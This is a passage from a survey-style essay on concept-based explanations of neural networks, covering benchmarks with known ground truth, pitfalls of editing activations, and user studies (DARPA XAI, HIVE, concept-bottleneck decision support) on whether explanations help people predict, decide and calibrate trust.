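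The comparison favored the baseline, which received the direction of the aspect's change and predicted ratings for all four aspects. TCAV received neither, so some of its error may reflect missing information rather than a wrong concept direction. But the baseline doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a user who wants to know how the model responds to bad food may gain little from a concept direction.

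### Benchmarks with known answers

People rarely change one concept in a review without changing something else, and their work is expensive. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call such edits an imperfect proxy for the concept's true effect. They write down a causal model of how a text is produced, change one concept, trace the effects through the causal model and have a language model write the resulting text. Their three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction. Across five language models, they found that existing explanation methods could be improved substantially.

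*LIBERTy* measures how the models respond. Other benchmarks plant a feature in the training data and assume that the network uses it. *CENDRe* (2026) extracts concepts from networks that classify signals such as the vibrations of faulty bearings. It explicitly states this assumption, because there is no direct ground truth about what such a network relies on. The assumption can be wrong, since with the coloured bars, colour predicted the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the network still ignored it. A benchmark that assumed the network used colour would mark a method wrong for correctly reporting that colour had no effect.

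*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) avoids this by comparing each concept's predicted importance with measured effects. Its test pictures contain eight pairs of features, such as red and green or left and right. For two of the pairs, the expected names were not significantly important. "Loops" and "spots" scored higher than "empty" and "filled", and "bars" and "cube" replaced "striped" and "solid". The new names suit the pictures, but choosing names after seeing the scores makes good agreement easier to achieve, and on real photographs nobody would know that the expected names were the wrong ones to try.

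A more controlled approach is to alter the network so that its reasons are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this with language models to test the metrics used to judge explanations. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and another to place it in Berlin. Both answer "no" when asked whether the tower is in Paris. The explanation "because it is in Rome" is right for the first copy and wrong for the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first. The benchmark supplies the explanations itself because an edited model may not mention the edit. It therefore tests the metrics more directly than it tests any method of explaining.

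The design of a concept bottleneck specifies how the answer is computed from the concept scores, so the doubt is about the scores themselves. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate datasets in which they control the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels. When a bottleneck fails, they can then tell whether the architecture or the data caused the failure.

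### When edits mislead

Editing a network's activations can produce combinations of activations that no input would. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the next layer outputs the difference between them, so the output is zero for every real picture. If both activations are 3 and a researcher sets one to zero, the output changes by 3, and the neuron appears to matter even though it has never affected an answer.

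Harradon and colleagues raise this objection and reply that an autoencoder learns which activations go together, so editing its maps and rebuilding the activations should keep the result realistic. That seems plausible for small changes, but setting a whole map to zero may be unusual. Vanian and colleagues insert amounts taken from real pictures, but one face's neutral point with another face's concepts is still a new combination. Editing the input carries less of this risk if the edited picture or text is plausible.

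The replacement value affects the result even when the replacement creates no impossible state. In the example at the start of this section, setting the "wheel" activation to zero lowered the output from 2.6 to 2.0. If pictures without wheels typically have an activation of 1, then 1 represents "no wheel" better than zero does, and setting the activation to 1 lowers the output only to 2.2.

A positive result from an edit that uses unrealistic values shows only that the later layers can respond to the direction. If the edit uses ordinary values, and equally large edits along random directions have much less effect, it is reasonable to conclude that the network uses whatever the direction represents, though that may not be the concept the direction is named after.

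That question is especially difficult to answer when concepts overlap. Suppose "handlebars" lies along (0.6, 0.8) in the same two-neuron layer. The activations (3, 1) contain 2.6 units of it, and removing them leaves (1.44, −1.08). This also removes more than half of "wheel", so a change in the output could come from the loss of either concept.

Input edits have a similar problem, because some concepts can't change alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition fails for concepts that exclude one another. In other cases, the researcher has to decide what else should change with the concept. For example, if a CV gains a university degree, the candidate's later jobs might be different too. Holding the jobs fixed measures the direct effect of the degree, and letting them change, as Toker and colleagues do, measures its total effect. Two studies could correctly report different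 numbers for the same network, so each has to state which effect it measures. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares such effects with language models' stated reasons for their answers, similarly distinguishes between replacing a concept and removing all information about it.

Negative results have a different weakness. Another part of the network may do the same job as the part being tested, as may have happened with Finzel and colleagues' teapots. Suppose two neurons both detect wheels and the output is the larger of their activations. If both activations are 3, removing either neuron leaves the output at 3, and only removing both brings it to zero. Bau and colleagues found that several neurons in their classifier matched the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head".

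Researchers can address this problem by removing neurons in groups, comparing the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size, and also trying to keep only the chosen group. The network failed without the 20 neurons for ski resorts and did nearly as well with little else. When removing a neuron or direction has no effect, this shows only that the network can do without that part on the inputs tested, and the network may still use the concept.

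Editing the input gives stronger evidence that a network doesn't use a concept, because the edit affects every neuron that represents the concept. If recolouring a bar never changes the output, the network doesn't use colour to classify those bars, even if many of its neurons represent colour. An average effect of zero doesn't show this, because a concept that raises the score by 0.5 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest also has an average effect of zero. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the predicted and actual effects of each edit.

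## Do concept explanations help the people who read them?

DARPA intended its explanations for end users, so it judged them by their effect on those users. Gunning and Aha say that only psychological experiments can establish whether an explanation works, though they concede that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient.

### How DARPA judged explanations

The program's framework had four main measures:

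- **User satisfaction:** how clear and useful people find the explanation.
- **Mental model:** how well they understand the system, including whether they can predict what it will do in a new situation.
- **Task performance:** whether the explanation improves their decisions.
- **Appropriate trust:** whether they know when to rely on the system and when not to.

The teams ran their experiments under four conditions. In three of them, the new system explained every decision, gave partial explanations, or explained none. The fourth used a conventional system without explanations as a control. Comparing full explanations with none isolates their effect, because both conditions use the same system. Partial explanations help identify which part of an explanation matters. For instance, a team could remove the sentences from EQUAS's explanations and keep the highlighted image regions.

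*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's experiments by the time it ended. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for example through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. The total covers many separate studies, so it indicates how much testing the teams did rather than how well the explanations worked. DARPA had planned to give the teams common test problems but decided that trying more approaches in more fields would be more valuable, which made the results harder to compare.

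Evaluators at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system for the studies' designs. It covered the task, the users, the explanations and their interface, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A high score meant that a study was well designed, even if its explanations were useless.

DARPA had also asked a team of psychologists to build a computational model of explanation and validate it against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, and the psychologists produced descriptive models instead. One model links an explanation to the user's satisfaction and mental model, and links these to performance and trust.

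Gunning and colleagues highlight the Berkeley team's finding that letting users give a system advice raised their trust more than explanations alone did. For example, in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, a 2019 paper on a driving model, a passenger can set a goal ("drive slow in a school zone") or point something out ("there is a pedestrian crossing"). People may trust such a system more because they can correct it, whether or not its explanations are accurate.

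None of the four measures compares an explanation with what happens inside the network, so an explanation that misstates how the network reached its output could still score well on them. Testing the mental model comes closest, because a false explanation should eventually lead the reader to a wrong prediction, but only on inputs where the false and true explanations imply different outputs.

### Predicting the network's answers

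*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) directly tested how well 1,150 online participants could predict a network's answers. The explanations were heat maps (saliency maps), which don't name any concepts. Participants saw five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with further examples. The new pictures came without explanations, because an explanation that gave away the answer would have let participants score perfectly.

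In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, it often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, made without the network.

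Fel and colleagues used the same test to compare CRAFT with ACE. CRAFT shows a heat map for each concept as well as typical crops, so they tested a version without the maps.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best heat map for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
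| CRAFT, concepts and their heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT's large lead on huskies and wolves depends on combining concepts with heat maps. Concepts alone scored 1.38, barely more than the best ordinary heat map. The figures for the heat maps and the group without explanations come from the earlier study, and each method had only about 30 participants per task, so small differences mean little.

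Colin and colleagues suggested that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which region of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. If the important region is the ear for both foxes, a map doesn't show which feature of the ear matters. Concepts should supply that information, but the scores were even lower with them.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, found no advantage for concepts either. They generated artificial pictures to control which attributes were biased and measure how much each one mattered to the network, then asked 240 participants to identify the attributes that mattered. Participants who compared pictures with the network's answers did better than those given concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to change to get another answer, worked about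 as well as the simple comparison and made some attributes easier to identify.

### Making decisions with concepts

Users rarely need to predict a network's answers. A doctor, for example, wants the right diagnosis even if the network gets it wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, therefore measured the accuracy of people's own decisions. They asked 363 people to tell legitimate emails from fraudulent ones, and 342 others to tell apart two species of sparrow in photographs. The bird concepts, such as "striped chest", are easier to check than the email concepts, such as "time pressure", which leave room for opinion.

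Each participant judged ten items. The model was right about eight of them and wrong about two. One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer, and a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The last group could change the concepts and watch the answer update.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
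| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Both groups shown concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither was significantly more accurate overall than the group shown only the model's answer. A person who accepted every answer from this model would score 80 per cent, so most of the improvement could have come from agreeing with the model more often.

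On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. This is the best evidence in the study that concepts help people notice a model's mistakes. The sparrow task showed no significant difference of this kind. People with editable concepts were right on about 60 per cent of the birds that the model misclassified, whereas the published averages imply that people working alone were right on roughly 69 per cent.

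About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the answer alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who edited may simply have been more motivated, but doubt that this fully explains the rise, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Participants mostly edited the right concepts, changing 33 per cent of the wrongly detected bird concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

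The conditions were favourable because there were only six concepts, and the researchers chose bird photographs in which all six were visible and checked the labels by hand. The concept boxes also told people which features to look at. A group that saw the six concept names without the model's readings would have shown how much the names alone helped.

An earlier study of concept bottlenecks, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), tested lay people on the card game Blackjack and experts on skin disease. According to Bogani and colleagues, it provides some evidence that editing concepts helps, particularly when the model is fairly inaccurate. But it had only 13 lay participants per condition, and its expert study had no comparison group without concepts.

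Dermatologists have tested explanations that use their own professional terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explainable AI system than with a standard one. If the images were split equally between melanomas and moles, each doctor correctly diagnosed less than half an image more on average. A related study by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reports both gains. That study had 116 participating clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*.

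The evidence on rules is more about trust than decisions. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and written language as explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. People's trust ratings rose with all three formats. Rules produced significant differences on five of the questionnaire's six scales, pictures on three and language on one. These rules didn't come from a neural network, and higher ratings don't show that the system deserved more trust.

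### When a convincing explanation supports a wrong answer

A network might classify a motorcycle as a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars". A reader who checks the picture finds both, so the explanation seems to confirm the answer, and it doesn't prompt the reader to look for an engine.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people believe a model's answers when they see its explanations, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It tested two kinds of heat map and two models that use prototypes. A prototype is a patch of a training picture that the model compares with a new picture, so it resembles a concept without a name. When participants saw a single answer about a bird with its explanation, they believed 66 to 76 per cent of the correct answers, but also 54 to 67 per cent of the wrong ones.

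The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. However, they had no group without explanations, because they had hidden the species names and such a group would have had no basis for judging the answers. The figures show that people believed most of the wrong answers when given explanations, but not how much the explanations added to that belief.

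In another task, participants saw four possible answers with their explanations and had to pick the correct one. This makes confirmation bias less likely, since all four can't be right. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. When the model was right about the bird, participants chose correctly 71 per cent of the time with the better heat map and 34 to 55 per cent of the time with prototypes. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly 26 per cent of the time with the same heat map. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE's participants did not see the activation values that prototype models use and had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. HIVE may therefore understate how useful prototypes are.

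Trust ratings can't show whether explanations help, because they rise whether or not the trust is justified. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. It cites controlled experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving the joint performance of person and machine. Measuring reliance isn't enough either, unless the researcher knows when people should have relied on the system. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values made people follow the system more often than no explanation did. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case, because every group then followed the system most of the time.

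To detect misplaced trust, a study needs to include wrong answers from the model and report them separately, as Bogani and colleagues did. It also needs one group that sees only the model's answers and another that works without the model. A fall in trust can be a good sign. When asked whether the model could outperform a human novice, people who edited concepts rated it lower in both of their experiments than people who saw only its answers, though this was the only question with that result. The lower rating may have been more accurate, because the people who edited concepts had been looking at the model's mistakes.

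### Is usefulness the right test?

Those who put the user first argue that an explanation nobody can use has failed, however accurate it is. A complete list of a network's weights would be faithful, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Colin and colleagues found that a standard test run on the network poorly predicted how useful heat maps were to people. The test removes the pixels that a heat map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Some of the heat maps that did best on it were among the least helpful to people.

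People can perform well even with a false explanation. Asking readers to predict a network's answers tests how well their mental model reproduces those answers. If a network recognises wolves by white ground but readers are told it uses snow, they will predict its answers correctly until they see a wolf on white sand. Better decisions are even weaker evidence about the network, since a good field guide would also help people tell sparrows apart without describing any network.

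Fel and colleagues accept that concepts which make sense to people may not be the ones a network uses, and they tested CRAFT on the network as well as on people. Sixt and colleagues combined the two kinds of test by checking people's conclusions against the attributes that influenced the network. A careful user study on similar cases may be enough for someone who only wants help with decisions. But an engineer who plans to retrain a network because an explanation attributes its answer to snow needs to know that removing the snow changes the answer.
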